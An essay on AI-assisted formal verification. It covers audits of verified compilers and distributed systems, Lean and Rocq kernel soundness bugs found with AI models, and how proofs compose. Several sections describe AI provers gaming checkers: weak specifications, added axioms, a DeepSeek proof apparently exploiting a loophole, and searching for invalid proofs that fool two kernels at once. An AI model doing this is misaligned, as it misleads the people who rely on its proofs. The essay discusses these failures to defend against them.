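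The time saved is also uncertain. The figure of 2.75 person-years for doing lf-lean without AI is an estimate, because nobody did the translation by hand. Lean FRO similarly estimates that an AI-assisted proof about a component of the Move programming language would have taken five to six months without AI. DeepMind's researchers took four weeks, but according to UA.News, earlier formal verification by the Signal Foundation helped them work faster.

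The work took four weeks, but DeepMind did it free of charge as research and did not disclose what it cost. *Pre-QED* lists the cost of generating proofs among the main things OSS-Verify has to reduce. For a company that pays for its own computing, a proof may still cost more than the faults it would prevent.

Proofs about machine code may be hard to maintain. Each applies to one compiled program, and even a small change to the source or the compiler settings can produce different instructions, so each new release needs a new or repaired proof. The seL4 team found that even a small code change can require extensive proof repairs. Agents may make such repairs routine, and Claude's new proofs for repaired libraries are an encouraging sign. Anthropic expects reuse of proofs to lower the cost further, since many programs contain the same library code.

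Specifications still take a lot of work to write. The DeepMind researchers say that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications. They also found that writing them against real code was a demanding test of the published research on the protocol. OSS-Verify avoided most of this work by reusing harnesses, but it proved much weaker theorems. Signal is also a favourable case because cryptographers have spent years defining secure messaging, whereas few companies could give an agent a comparable account of what their billing software must do.

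The blogger astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists two obstacles to formal verification besides cost: suitable tools are sometimes missing, and people may not adopt verified code. AI can help write tools, but a company still has to replace software that works well enough with a verified version, which it must test, install and support. Proofs about existing code, such as libsignal, avoid the adoption problem because users don't have to switch to anything new.

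## Audits of software that had been proved correct

Anyone who relies on a verified program needs to know how often such software still fails, and why. Auditors find out by attacking it. They take a program that comes with a machine-checked proof, run it on huge numbers of random inputs or read its code and specification closely, and trace each failure to its cause. If the cause is not in the proved code, it lies in one of these places:

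- the specification, which may be too weak or simply wrong
- unproved code around the proved part, such as code that reads files or sends messages
- the rest of the trusted base, such as a run-time system or the formal description of a processor
- the verification tool, which may report success when a proof has failed

### Random programs against CompCert

Testing a compiler on random programs is difficult because nobody knows in advance what those programs should print. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, avoided this problem by comparing compilers with each other. Their tool, Csmith, writes a random C program that ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. Several compilers translate the program, and if one version prints a different number from the rest, its compiler is probably at fault. The comparison is fair only if C allows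 exactly one result, so Csmith's programs must avoid 191 kinds of operation that C leaves undefined, and their results must not depend on any of 52 choices that C leaves to the compiler.

In three years they reported more than 325 faults to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program, and CompCert was no exception. One of its faults concerned this expression:

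−1 <= (1 && x)

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the result should be 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0 because the compiler did not treat the comparison as signed. This fault and five like it were in the unproved front end, which prepared the source for the proved passes. Those passes correctly translated a program that was already wrong. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover such conversions.

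Two more faults came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has 16 bits for an offset, enough for −32,768 to 32,767, but the description left out this limit. CompCert could therefore generate an offset of −44,432 without contradicting its proof, which relied on that description. The assembler, which turns CompCert's instructions into machine code, rejected the offset, so the error did no harm in this case.

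By contrast, Csmith found no faults in the middle of CompCert, where most optimisations take place, although it found faults there in every other compiler. By early 2011, after about six processor-years of testing, Yang and colleagues could no longer make CompCert's development version produce wrong code, which was true of no other compiler they tested. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result doesn't cover those parts of C.

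### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps its data on several servers, which must stay consistent even when messages get lost or a server crashes. The rules for this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes whose protocols had been proved correct: IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, written in Coq. They read the code, deliberately disrupted the network and the disk, and spent more than eight months looking for protocol faults. They found 16 faults, but none were in a protocol.

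Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the thin and mostly unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for instance, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events but deleted the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can drop or duplicate packets. If a packet arrived twice, a server could apply an old update again on top of a newer one.

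One of the eleven bugs is harder to classify because it involved a function that Coq had generated from proved code. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server crashed while using this function to list the missing requests. The function was mathematically correct, but it called itself once for each request and ran out of stack memory, which the theorem did not cover.

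IronFleet's verification tools had three faults. The program that ran Dafny on each file stopped reading Dafny's report too early and missed the message that the solver had crashed, so it reported success for any program, even one containing a false claim. The solver supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with libraries for a different type of processor. Separately, if a user interrupted a run, Dafny reported that it had found no errors. None of these faults was in the code that reasons about proofs, but a developer could not have detected them from a "verified" result.

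Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of fault reports for four widely used distributed systems without proofs, and found 12 protocol faults, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, because those systems have far more features and users than the prototypes. They explain the difference by arguing that a proved component can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes an error and the specification or the verifier is wrong in just the way that hides it.

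Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, to find which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. This criticism is fair, because the study shows that proofs kept faults out of the protocols, but not that eight months of proof work would have made the software more reliable than eight months of testing.

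It also matters that the proofs covered the code and not only the design. Raft, the protocol in Verdi, has had a formal specification for years, and many companies have implemented it by hand. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes faults in some of that code. Antithesis, which sells testing, agrees that a formal specification prevents a great many errors, but argues that programmers bring their own assumptions when they turn the specification into code.

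### The fuzzing of lean-zip

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan audited lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. He describes the audit in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). Before giving the code to a Claude agent, he removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of the code's correctness would not lead the agent to give up early. He also removed an optional link to the original C library, so that any fault would be in the Lean version.

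Claude ran 16 fuzzers on compression, decompression and the unpacking of several kinds of archive, for a total of 105,823,818 runs over about 19 hours. Claude also wrote 48 files modelled on known weaknesses of zlib, and used tools that detect when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. It found no reads or writes outside an array, and no use of memory the program had already released, in the code generated from Lean.

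The audit found two faults. One was in the module that opens archive files, which used the content size stated in an archive's header without checking it. A tiny file with an enormous stated size made the program request more memory than the computer had and crash, so an attacker could use such a file to stop a service. The standard unzip program first compares the stated size with the size of the file. The fault did not contradict any proof, because the archive module had no specification and no theorems.

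The other fault was in Lean's run-time system, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the size calculation overflowed and the system reserved a very small block, so the program could write past the end of it. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 released by the time Gopinathan published his account, when a fix was still pending. The round-trip theorem remains true, but it gives no protection if the run-time system corrupts the program's memory.

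The 105 million runs are better evidence about memory safety than about the theorem. Lean prevents most out-of-range access in any program, proved or not. Claude, which had not been told that the library had proofs, called the library one of the most memory-safe it had analysed and credited Lean's type system. An unproved Lean version of zlib might have done nearly as well on the memory tests while still decompressing some files incorrectly.

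Leaving part of a financial program unproved can be expensive. Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as programs on a blockchain, lost about $128 million in November 2025, even though parts of it had been formally verified. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* reports that about 80% of a year's losses began outside the blockchain programs, for example with stolen keys, and proofs about code would not have prevented them. Nethermind sells such proofs, so it has little reason to exaggerate this figure.

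### Faults in the specification

Testing a program with random inputs can expose crashes but not a specification that is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues found two such faults by reading. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. If a network duplicates the request "add 1 to the counter", a system that meets the specification may add 2. IronFleet's code removed duplicates, but Dafny still accepted the program after the auditors changed seven lines to switch this off.

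IronFleet's developers had known about the omission and did not consider it a fault, because they thought the property they had promised did not require what was omitted. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. The disagreement shows that two groups of specialists can read the same specification and expect different things from it.

The other fault was in an example program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that a user who can see a post can also see its photo. Instead, it tested whether the post existed and then asserted that it did. The assertion could never fail, so proving it showed nothing about the photo.

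A contradictory precondition, which makes any postcondition provable, has a similar effect on a larger scale. An entry may have won a 2026 contest this way. The contest was for zero-knowledge circuits, which let someone prove that secret data passes a check, such as having a valid signature, without revealing the data. Each circuit is a list of equations, and smaller circuits take less computation to use. According to zkSecurity's *zk.golf*, anyone may submit a circuit of any design, including one written by an AI model, if a Lean proof shows that it meets the organisers' specification, and the smallest circuit wins.

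Let A(x) be the precondition on the input x, and S(x, y) the required relation between input and output. Roughly, the proof has to establish two things:

soundness: for all x and y, if A(x) holds and the circuit accepts x and y, then S(x, y) holds

completeness: for every x, if A(x) holds, then the circuit accepts x with some y

The contest would be pointless if it required only soundness. A circuit whose only equation is 1 = 0 accepts nothing, so it is sound for every specification, and hardly any circuit could be smaller. Requiring completeness rules that circuit out, and zkSecurity expected the two requirements together to determine the right circuit. But both requirements apply only to inputs x for which A(x) holds. If A is false for every input, every circuit meets both, including 1 = 0.

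A short post, *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, claims that a group called QED Audit took over the leaderboard by making the precondition false. The account is second-hand, its writer was not sure that this was exactly the method, and it doesn't explain how an entrant could have changed a precondition that the organisers wrote. It therefore isn't good evidence of what happened in the contest, although any conclusion does follow logically from a false precondition.

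### Can a formal proof be careless work?

Some proof engineers object more broadly to the claim that formal verification protects against "slop", the careless work that AI models can produce in bulk. A theorem may be trivial by accident. For example, somebody might prove that a translation from Python to Lean preserves a program's meaning if the program finishes, but never prove that it finishes. An AI model may also replace a complicated program with a simpler one and verify that instead, leaving out the parts where people expected faults. Or it may add an axiom to make the proof easier. The checker will accept all of these unless someone has set it up to reject them.

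It is also hard to decide how much of the system a proof should cover. Including the compiler and the processor makes the theorem stronger, but it also makes the theorem's statement longer, and somebody then has to review the description of the processor as well. These engineers conclude that a reviewer should treat an AI model as a possible cheat rather than a trustworthy colleague who sometimes makes mistakes.

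Others reply that writing the software in the proof assistant's own language, as with lean-zip, avoids much of this, because there is then no separate original that the proved version might differ from. But the fault in Lean's run-time system shows that this doesn't remove every gap, and most companies will probably keep using languages such as Python. Another reply is that proof assistants withstand cheating much better than the alternatives, and that their remaining weaknesses come from a lack of effort on this problem rather than anything fundamental. Someone can also write the main theorem with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors in it are at least not ones the model introduced to make its task easier.

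The objection seems right about specifications. Two gaps got through in IronFleet and Chapar even though nobody on those projects stood to gain from a weak specification, and errors also got through in CLEVER's reference specifications. An AI model rewarded for passing the checker does have an incentive to write a weak one. But nearly all the examples concern a theorem's statement or assumptions, so they are mainly a reason for people to put more work into specifications, and a much weaker reason to doubt that a checked proof establishes its theorem.

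### How to test a specification

One way to test a specification is to damage the program on purpose and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds after a serious change, the specification is probably too weak. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically for Dafny programs by altering conditions, blocking updates or deleting statements at random. The tool disabled IronFleet's removal of duplicates in ways that Dafny still accepted. This took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts in the three functions they tried. It was difficult partly because IronFleet has separate descriptions of its protocol and implementation, so both needed matching changes.

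A proof that still holds after a change is not conclusive, because the change may have been harmless, for instance if it affected only speed. A failed proof is not conclusive either, unlike the proofs of insecurity that AlphaProof Code produced for the old Signal bugs.

A false precondition is easier to detect. The checker can require one more proof:

there is an input x for which A(x) holds

This check would block the trick reported from the circuit contest, but a precondition that allows only the list [3, 1, 2] would still pass. It is safer to collect inputs from real use and prove that each satisfies the precondition. Including a two-gigabyte file would have exposed lean-zip's size limit.

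One can also test a specification by proving consequences of it, without looking at any program. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved in Dafny that the counter could have any value after a single request. No user would want this behavior, so the combined specification is missing something. Fonseca and colleagues recommend having people who did not write the specification create these tests. Proving an application correct on top of a specification can expose similar gaps, because the proof will fail if the specification guarantees too little. The application's own specification then needs testing too.

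These tests help only if the generator can't alter the specification afterwards. In 2026, Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, ran a contest to improve Solidus, a verified compiler for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Entrants could rewrite any part of the compiler and its proof but not the specification, and an automatic check looked for added axioms.

Unproved code and verification tools need ordinary tests. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests that duplicate packets, interrupt disk writes and make system calls fail. They also gave the verification tools tasks that should fail, to check that the tools reported failure. Their toolkit detects 13 of the 16 faults, but they built it after finding those faults, so this doesn't show how many new ones it would catch. Companies have also begun to pay for expert reviews of the formal verification work. zkSecurity's *ZK/SEC Quarterly* (2026)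 describes a three-week audit of a formalisation called Ironwood. The auditors examined what the proof covers, what it assumes, and how it relates to the real software.

The table below groups the faults from the three audits by where they occurred. It leaves out a handful of crashes in CompCert and counts Verdi's stack overflow with the unproved code, as Fonseca and colleagues did. Only their audit examined specifications and verification tools. The totals are not a ranking, because the auditors spent very different amounts of time on very different kinds of programs.

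| Audit | Software | Proved code | Specification | Unproved code around it | Rest of the trusted base | Verification tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | CompCert | 0 | not examined | 6 | 2 | not examined |
| Fonseca and colleagues | IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fonseca and colleagues | Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fonseca and colleagues | Chapar | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
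| kirancodes.me | lean-zip | 0 | not examined | 1 | 1 | not examined |

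## Audits of the proof checkers

Nobody has read all 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote for OSS-Verify, and nobody has to, as long as Rocq's kernel is sound. But if a kernel accepts one proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, it will accept a "proof" that any program is correct. Multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by n gives 0 = n for every n, so all numbers are equal. The program that always returns the empty list then meets the full sorting specification, because count(v, *out*) and count(v, *in*) are both numbers, so they are equal. Auditors of proof checkers look for such contradictions, and in 2026 AI models helped them find many.

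### Proofs without readers

In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs about programs would never be as important to software as proofs are to mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, explaining it to colleagues, simplifying it and using its result elsewhere, which tends to expose errors. A proof that a program is correct is long and dull, so nobody does this with it. De Millo and colleagues added that real programs keep changing and have complicated specifications. In a 1977 version of the paper, they had said that program verification was "bound to fail in its primary purpose".

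The paper has annoyed people ever since. Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* the same year. He later credited the paper with some excellent observations, but complained that it offered a choice between engineers who ignore verification completely and verification's most naive supporters. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recalls that when Harry Lewis chose the paper for a book of classics, one of Lewis's colleagues objected to its polemical tone.

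One part of the argument is outdated. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that Bertrand Russell had filled three enormous volumes of formal logic without getting past elementary arithmetic, but Lean's mathematical library now contains more than 270,000 theorems, according to Lean's developers.

The usual reply to the rest of the objection is that people can read the kernel instead of the proofs, because the kernel is short, it is the same for every theorem, and many experts have a reason to inspect it. This reply works only if inspection finds the kernel's faults.

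### What the searches found

In *Lean4Lean*, Mario Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness fault in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Some soundness faults came in when Lean 4 added features to the kernel, mostly for speed. These features included arithmetic on very large numbers, nested inductive types, and a built-in way to extract a field from a record.

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin, who had started the collaboration on five-state Turing machines, used Claude Opus 4.6 to search several checkers for proofs of a contradiction. The search found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda (an independent checker for Lean proofs), and none in Lean's official kernel. This result does not prove that the official kernel is sound.

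On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a fault in that kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel accepted certain definitions without checking them for stray variables. To exploit this, an attacker had to run a program in the same process as the kernel, and an attacker who could do that could already cheat in cruder ways.

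The next fault was more serious. The Collatz conjecture, which is still open, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even and multiplied by 3 and increased by 1 when odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, who had also worked on CakeML, published a refutation in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

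skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes De Moura's account of what went wrong. The fault was in the handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type lists the ways of building its values. For example, a tree can be a node that holds a list of smaller trees, and this type is nested because trees occur inside another type, lists. As *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains, Lean's kernel temporarily rewrites a nested declaration as several simpler ones that refer to each other. If a type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the parameter disappeared in the rewriting, and the kernel never checked what stood there. A malformed expression in that place could lead to a contradiction.

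Someone writing ordinary Lean code would not have run into this, because the part of Lean that processes source code catches the malformed expression. Kumar's proof bypassed that part and passed the declaration straight to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had audited lean-zip, reduced the proof to a short contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

People noticed the false theorem because the conjecture is famous. If the same trick had "proved" that an image decoder never crashes, few people would have had reason to doubt it.

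The developers then examined the kernel more thoroughly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists three further soundness faults and several precautionary changes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, lists three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found using the company's internal models. One of these was in the run-time system, where Gopinathan had found the memory overflow. That makes eight faults in less than two months, in the kernel and the code it relies on. The table shows five of them and how nanoda performed on each.

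| Fixed | Fault | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | stray variables allowed in some definitions | not reported |
| 28 July | unused parameters not checked | only an outdated version, because of a separate fault |
| 14 September | answers to some questions depended on which questions came before | no |
| 14 September | a rule about extracting fields skipped when an expression's type was unclear | yes |
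| 14 September | a counter overflowed and corrupted memory | not affected |

The March search was therefore weak evidence that Lean's official kernel was sound. Lean 3's clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could search it with models like these. The kernel is small enough to inspect, as the standard reply to De Millo and colleagues held, but readers found fewer of its faults than that reply implied they would. Anyone could read Lean's kernel, yet several of these faults were found only when AI models searched for them.

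A fault in a checker is easier to recover from than a fault in a specification, because a repaired kernel can check the stored proofs again. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests checkers for Lean, shows that the official kernel of version 4.35.0 still accepts the whole mathematical library, so the library did not depend on any of the faults fixed by then. The check takes about 34 minutes of processor time. However, a company that has already installed a program because of a false proof still has to discover the error and remove the program.

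### A contradiction without a kernel fault

A kernel that works correctly can also accept a contradiction. The security company Trail of Bits found such a case while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and describes it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Its “proof” takes only a few lines, while Anthropic's version in Lean runs to 13 million.

Lean has two versions of the function that extracts a piece of a text: a definition used in proofs and fast compiled code. Given an extremely large position, the definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the entire original. One of Lean's proof commands runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom. Trail of Bits used this command to prove that the piece was not empty, proved from the definition that it was empty, and derived Fermat's theorem from the contradiction.

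The kernel correctly checked a proof that relied on a false axiom. Lean's editor marked the proof as accepted, but the extra axiom appeared when Trail of Bits used Lean's command to list the axioms the theorem depends on. For an ordinary proof, this list contains at most three standard axioms, and any gap in a proof appears as another, so the list would have warned anyone who looked at it. However, in a discussion of how to check AI-written proofs, Rute (2025) had pointed out that the commands that print the list are user-interface code that may contain bugs, and said that a serious checker should work out the axioms for itself.

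### Keeping the proof writer away from the checker

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A model can exploit a loophole without intending to, and Kudryashov and Rute (2025) discussed a proof in which a DeepSeek model had apparently done so. Lean gave none of its usual warnings about an unfinished proof, but it never added the theorem to its record of proved results. The tool lean4checker, which rechecks recorded theorems with the kernel, therefore found nothing wrong.

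A Lean file is also a program. The commands that build a proof can run any code, including code that interferes with the checker or changes the theorem's statement. A tool called comparator guards against this. According to Lean's *Comparator*, it works roughly as follows:

1. The person who wants a theorem proved writes its statement in a "challenge" file. The other party supplies a "solution" file with the same statement and a proof.
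2. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the code can change, and exports the result as data.
3. It checks that every definition the statement uses is the same in both files. Otherwise, the solution could redefine "sorted" to mean something trivial.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It sends the exported proof through Lean's kernel, and optionally through nanoda as well.

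Comparator would have rejected the Fermat proof because of the extra axiom. The fault fixed on 22 July did not affect it either, because it never runs the attacker's code in the same process as the kernel. But it would have accepted the false Collatz refutation, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The malformed expression was part of the proof itself, so sandboxing the code could not stop it from reaching the kernel.

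Users also have to trust the sandbox and the operating system. The current sandbox tool has a known weakness, and comparator's instructions include a workaround to use until a new version of Linux fixes the problem. Comparator's guarantee no longer holds if someone has already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, because the solution may have altered the challenge file.

Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, a solver may have to prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement S, which the solver is supposed to define as either "true" or "false". The solver can instead define S as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial. Comparator's developers say that someone must always review such solutions separately. A generator that writes its own specification has the same freedom on a larger scale.

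### Why two kernels can be fooled together

De Moura argues in *Who Watches the Provers?* for several kernels written by different people. Lean's developers similarly argued in June 2026 that disagreement between kernels exposes faults that neither would catch alone. Csmith found compiler faults in much the same way. Extra checks also take little time, since the fastest entry in the Lean Kernel Arena checks Lean's mathematical library in about a minute.

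A second kernel helps a great deal in catching honest mistakes. If each of two kernels wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a thousand, and their faults are independent, both will accept only about one in a million. But this calculation assumes that invalid proofs arrive at random. A model that optimises for acceptance needs to find only one invalid proof that both kernels accept, however rare such proofs are.

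Such a proof can exist even when the kernels have no fault in common. If one kernel skips a check at a certain place and the other accepts a certain malformed expression, the proof can put that expression in that place. Kumar's Collatz refutation did this. Nanoda checked the parameters that the official kernel skipped, but it did not verify a type name in expressions that extract a field from a record. The refutation put a malformed expression of this kind in one of those parameters, and the old nanoda accepted it.

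Nobody knows whether the model was looking for such a combination. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda fault shortly before, and its fix came out a week before the fault in Lean's kernel was reported. According to the postmortem, as quoted by skybrian, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggests that models able to find such faults had only just become available.

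De Moura concludes in his postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof required two distinct faults, but that users need current versions of both kernels. This seems right but incomplete. Each additional kernel means that an attacker needs another fault, unless the kernels share one, which can happen when different people implement the same rule and overlook the same case. In September, Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted a proof based on the same mistake about extracting fields.

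There are also fewer independent kernels than the total suggests. In late November 2026, the arena had 36 entries, in languages including COBOL and TeX. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as derived directly from the official C++ kernel and "not really an independent implementation". It had the July fault too. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes sonanoda as a variant of nanoda. Of the 36 entries, nine accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs in the arena's tests. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean accepted none, but developers can repair a kernel until it passes a public test, so passing is weak evidence that a kernel has no undiscovered faults.

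One precaution is to keep one checker out of the process that trains or guides the generator, so the generator never learns from that checker's results. The generator can still analyze the checker's source code if it is public, but it can't try thousands of variations and see which ones pass.

### A smaller kernel

Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, draws a different lesson from the Collatz case. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he asks why the kernels of Lean and Rocq have to do so much. He says he isn't writing to gloat, since people have found soundness faults in Isabelle too.

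Both kernels contain detailed rules for inductive types and recursive functions. The proof assistant HOL Light has a kernel of about 500 lines, with no rules for either. Tools outside the kernel construct such types and functions from simpler ones, and the kernel checks each step. A mistake in these tools can make a construction fail, but the kernel won't accept a false theorem as a result. Paulson observes that only systems that keep whole proofs as objects seem to need so much in the kernel.

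The faults of 2026 partly support Paulson. The July fault was in nested inductive types, and nanoda's fault and one of the September faults concerned extracting fields. Lean 4 had added both features to its kernel. The theory of nested types is also unsettled. *Nested Inductive Types for Rocq and Lean*, a talk given in January 2026, argued that neither system supports them adequately, partly because of their rules about which definitions to allow. But other faults came from shortcuts for speed and from memory management, and even a simple logic needs an efficient implementation. Stored proofs also let another kernel check the same proof later, an advantage that Paulson's preferred design gives up by default.

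### Checkers with proofs of their own

Some researchers have tried to prove the checker itself correct, as Davis and Myreen did for Milawa. Because a consistent logic can't prove its own consistency, each such proof has to assume something that the checker's logic can't prove.

The MetaRocq project has written a checker for the core of Rocq's logic and proved in Rocq that the checker follows that logic's rules. The proof assumes that evaluating a well-formed expression always finishes, which could not be proved in Rocq without proving Rocq's logic consistent. Rocq's users normally run a different kernel, written in OCaml, so a bug in that kernel can still let a false proof through.

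*Lean4Lean* has similar aims for Lean. Carneiro had already shown that an earlier version of Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory, extended with certain large cardinals, is consistent. Lean 4 added features, so this proof no longer applies directly. Lean4lean is a working checker written in Lean, so Carneiro can prove theorems about its code, but he had taken only the first steps when he described the project. De Moura attributes the July fault to an error in the implementation, not in Lean's logic, and lean4lean had copied that error. An attempt to complete the proof that lean4lean follows the rules of the logic would have failed at the missing check.

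The audit of Candle, a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, goes furthest. Its creators, including Myreen and Kumar, proved in HOL4 that Candle's machine code produces only theorems that are true in its logic. This was feasible partly because HOL Light's kernel is small, which also supports Paulson's view.

Candle's users still have to trust HOL4, but the two kernels face different risks. An AI model can keep sending Candle proofs in search of an invalid one that it accepts. It can't do the same to HOL4, because people finished the HOL4 proof about Candle before the model started. The model can succeed only if Candle already has a fault, and if HOL4 made an error on a proof written in good faith that happened to hide that fault. If an AI model also writes the proof about the checker, HOL4 has to withstand the same kind of search.

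## From proved components to a proved whole system

The theorem about Candle joins proofs about a logic, a kernel and a compiler into one statement about machine code. Most verified software has no comparable theorem. A company may use a proved encryption library, a proved file parser and a proved operating-system kernel, each from a different team, and still not know what happens when one passes data to another. Of the 16 faults that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems, 11 were in the code that connected the proved part to its surroundings.

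### Contracts and how they combine

A contract states what a component assumes of its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. For a single function, these are the precondition and the postcondition. Namjoshi and Trefler (2000) give a typical assume–guarantee rule for two components M₁ and M₂:

if M₁ guarantees h whenever f holds, and M₂ guarantees g whenever h holds, then together they guarantee g whenever f holds

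The condition h is both M₁'s guarantee and M₂'s assumption, so it disappears from the conclusion. The condition f remains, and something outside the two components has to ensure it. In a larger system, every assumption must follow from another component's guarantee or from a fact about the environment. If even one does not, the component proofs don't establish the theorem about the whole system.

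Finding a suitable h can be hard. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) studies a similar rule for programs that exchange messages. Let A be a description of M₂ that allows everything M₂ can do. If M₁ meets a requirement P when it runs alongside A, then M₁ and M₂ together meet P, because any run in which M₁ and M₂ broke P would also be possible with M₁ and A. If the whole system meets P, a suitable A always exists, because M₂ itself will do. But using M₂ saves no work, so the rule is useful only if somebody finds a much simpler A.

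### A pump that stops too soon

Suppose a medical pump takes 3 seconds to deliver one millilitre. A planner converts the prescribed volume v into a running time, and a driver runs the motor. Different teams have proved that the two programs meet these contracts:

planner: if 1 ≤ v ≤ 50, it returns t = 3·v

driver: if d ≥ 1, it runs the pump for d milliseconds

The planner's team meant the run time to be in seconds, but the driver reads it as milliseconds. For a dose of 10 ml, the planner returns 30, the driver runs the pump for 30 milliseconds, and the patient receives 0.01 ml.

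Neither proof contains an error, and the assume–guarantee rule applies because 3·v is always at least 1, as the driver requires. The rule gives a true theorem, that the pump runs for 3·v milliseconds. But the patient is supposed to receive v millilitres, which takes 3,000·v milliseconds. Proving that the system meets this requirement would mean showing that 3·v = 3,000·v, which is false for every permitted dose. Attempting the proof would have exposed the mistake at once, but someone has to state the requirement for the whole system first.

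The repair is to put the unit into the planner's contract:

planner: if 1 ≤ v ≤ 50, running the pump for t seconds delivers v millilitres

The code between the two programs now has to pass d = 1,000·t, and the requirement follows. The multiplication also adds the condition that d must fit in the driver's number type. If the driver stores d as a 16-bit number, the largest possible value is 65,535, but a dose of 22 ml needs 66,000. The proof will then fail until someone gives the driver a larger number type or lowers the maximum dose to 21 ml.

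Programmers can also give seconds and milliseconds different types, so the compiler rejects the original connection. This takes little effort and works well for units. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton-seconds.

### Components that depend on each other

The planner does not depend on the driver, but many components depend on each other. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes two processes that find the greatest common divisor of a and b. Process A subtracts b from a whenever a > b, and process B subtracts a from b whenever b > a. Starting from 12 and 8, they reach 4 and 8, then 4 and 4. If A first copies b and then subtracts the copy, the result is correct only if b does not change while a > b. Process B guarantees this, and relies on A to keep a unchanged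 while b > a.

This kind of mutual dependence can also make an argument invalid. In another of Abadi and Lamport's examples, the variables c and d both start at 0. One process keeps copying d into c, while the other keeps copying c into d. The processes satisfy both of these pairs of contracts:

| | Process that sets c | Process that sets d |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | if d is always 0, c is always 0 | if c is always 0, d is always 0 |
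| Eventually 1 | if d is eventually 1, c is eventually 1 | if c is eventually 1, d is eventually 1 |

In each row, one process guarantees exactly what the other assumes. For "always 0", both variables do stay at 0. One variable would have to change first, and the process that changed it would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held. For "eventually 1", the same reasoning would show that both variables reach 1, but they stay at 0 forever. A process never breaks this guarantee at any particular moment, because it could still keep it later. The procrastination paradox is similar because every version of the program relies on a later one to press the button.

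A safety property is one that can fail only at a definite moment, such as "c is always 0". Circular reasoning is easiest to justify when the assumptions are safety properties. For "eventually" properties, the designer usually has to break the circle. For example, if two services each wait for the other's first message before sending anything, the designer can require one to send a message when it starts, without assuming anything about the other. Maier (2003) proved that sound circular assume–guarantee rules are incomplete, so a system can have a property that these rules cannot establish from its parts.

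### Proofs and probabilities

Testing and operating experience give failure rates, which combine much less favourably than proofs. A system that needs all 100 of its parts, each working 99% of the time and failing independently, works only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. But if the theorems about all 100 parts are true, and every assumption in them about another part matches one of the guarantees, the theorem about the whole system is also true.

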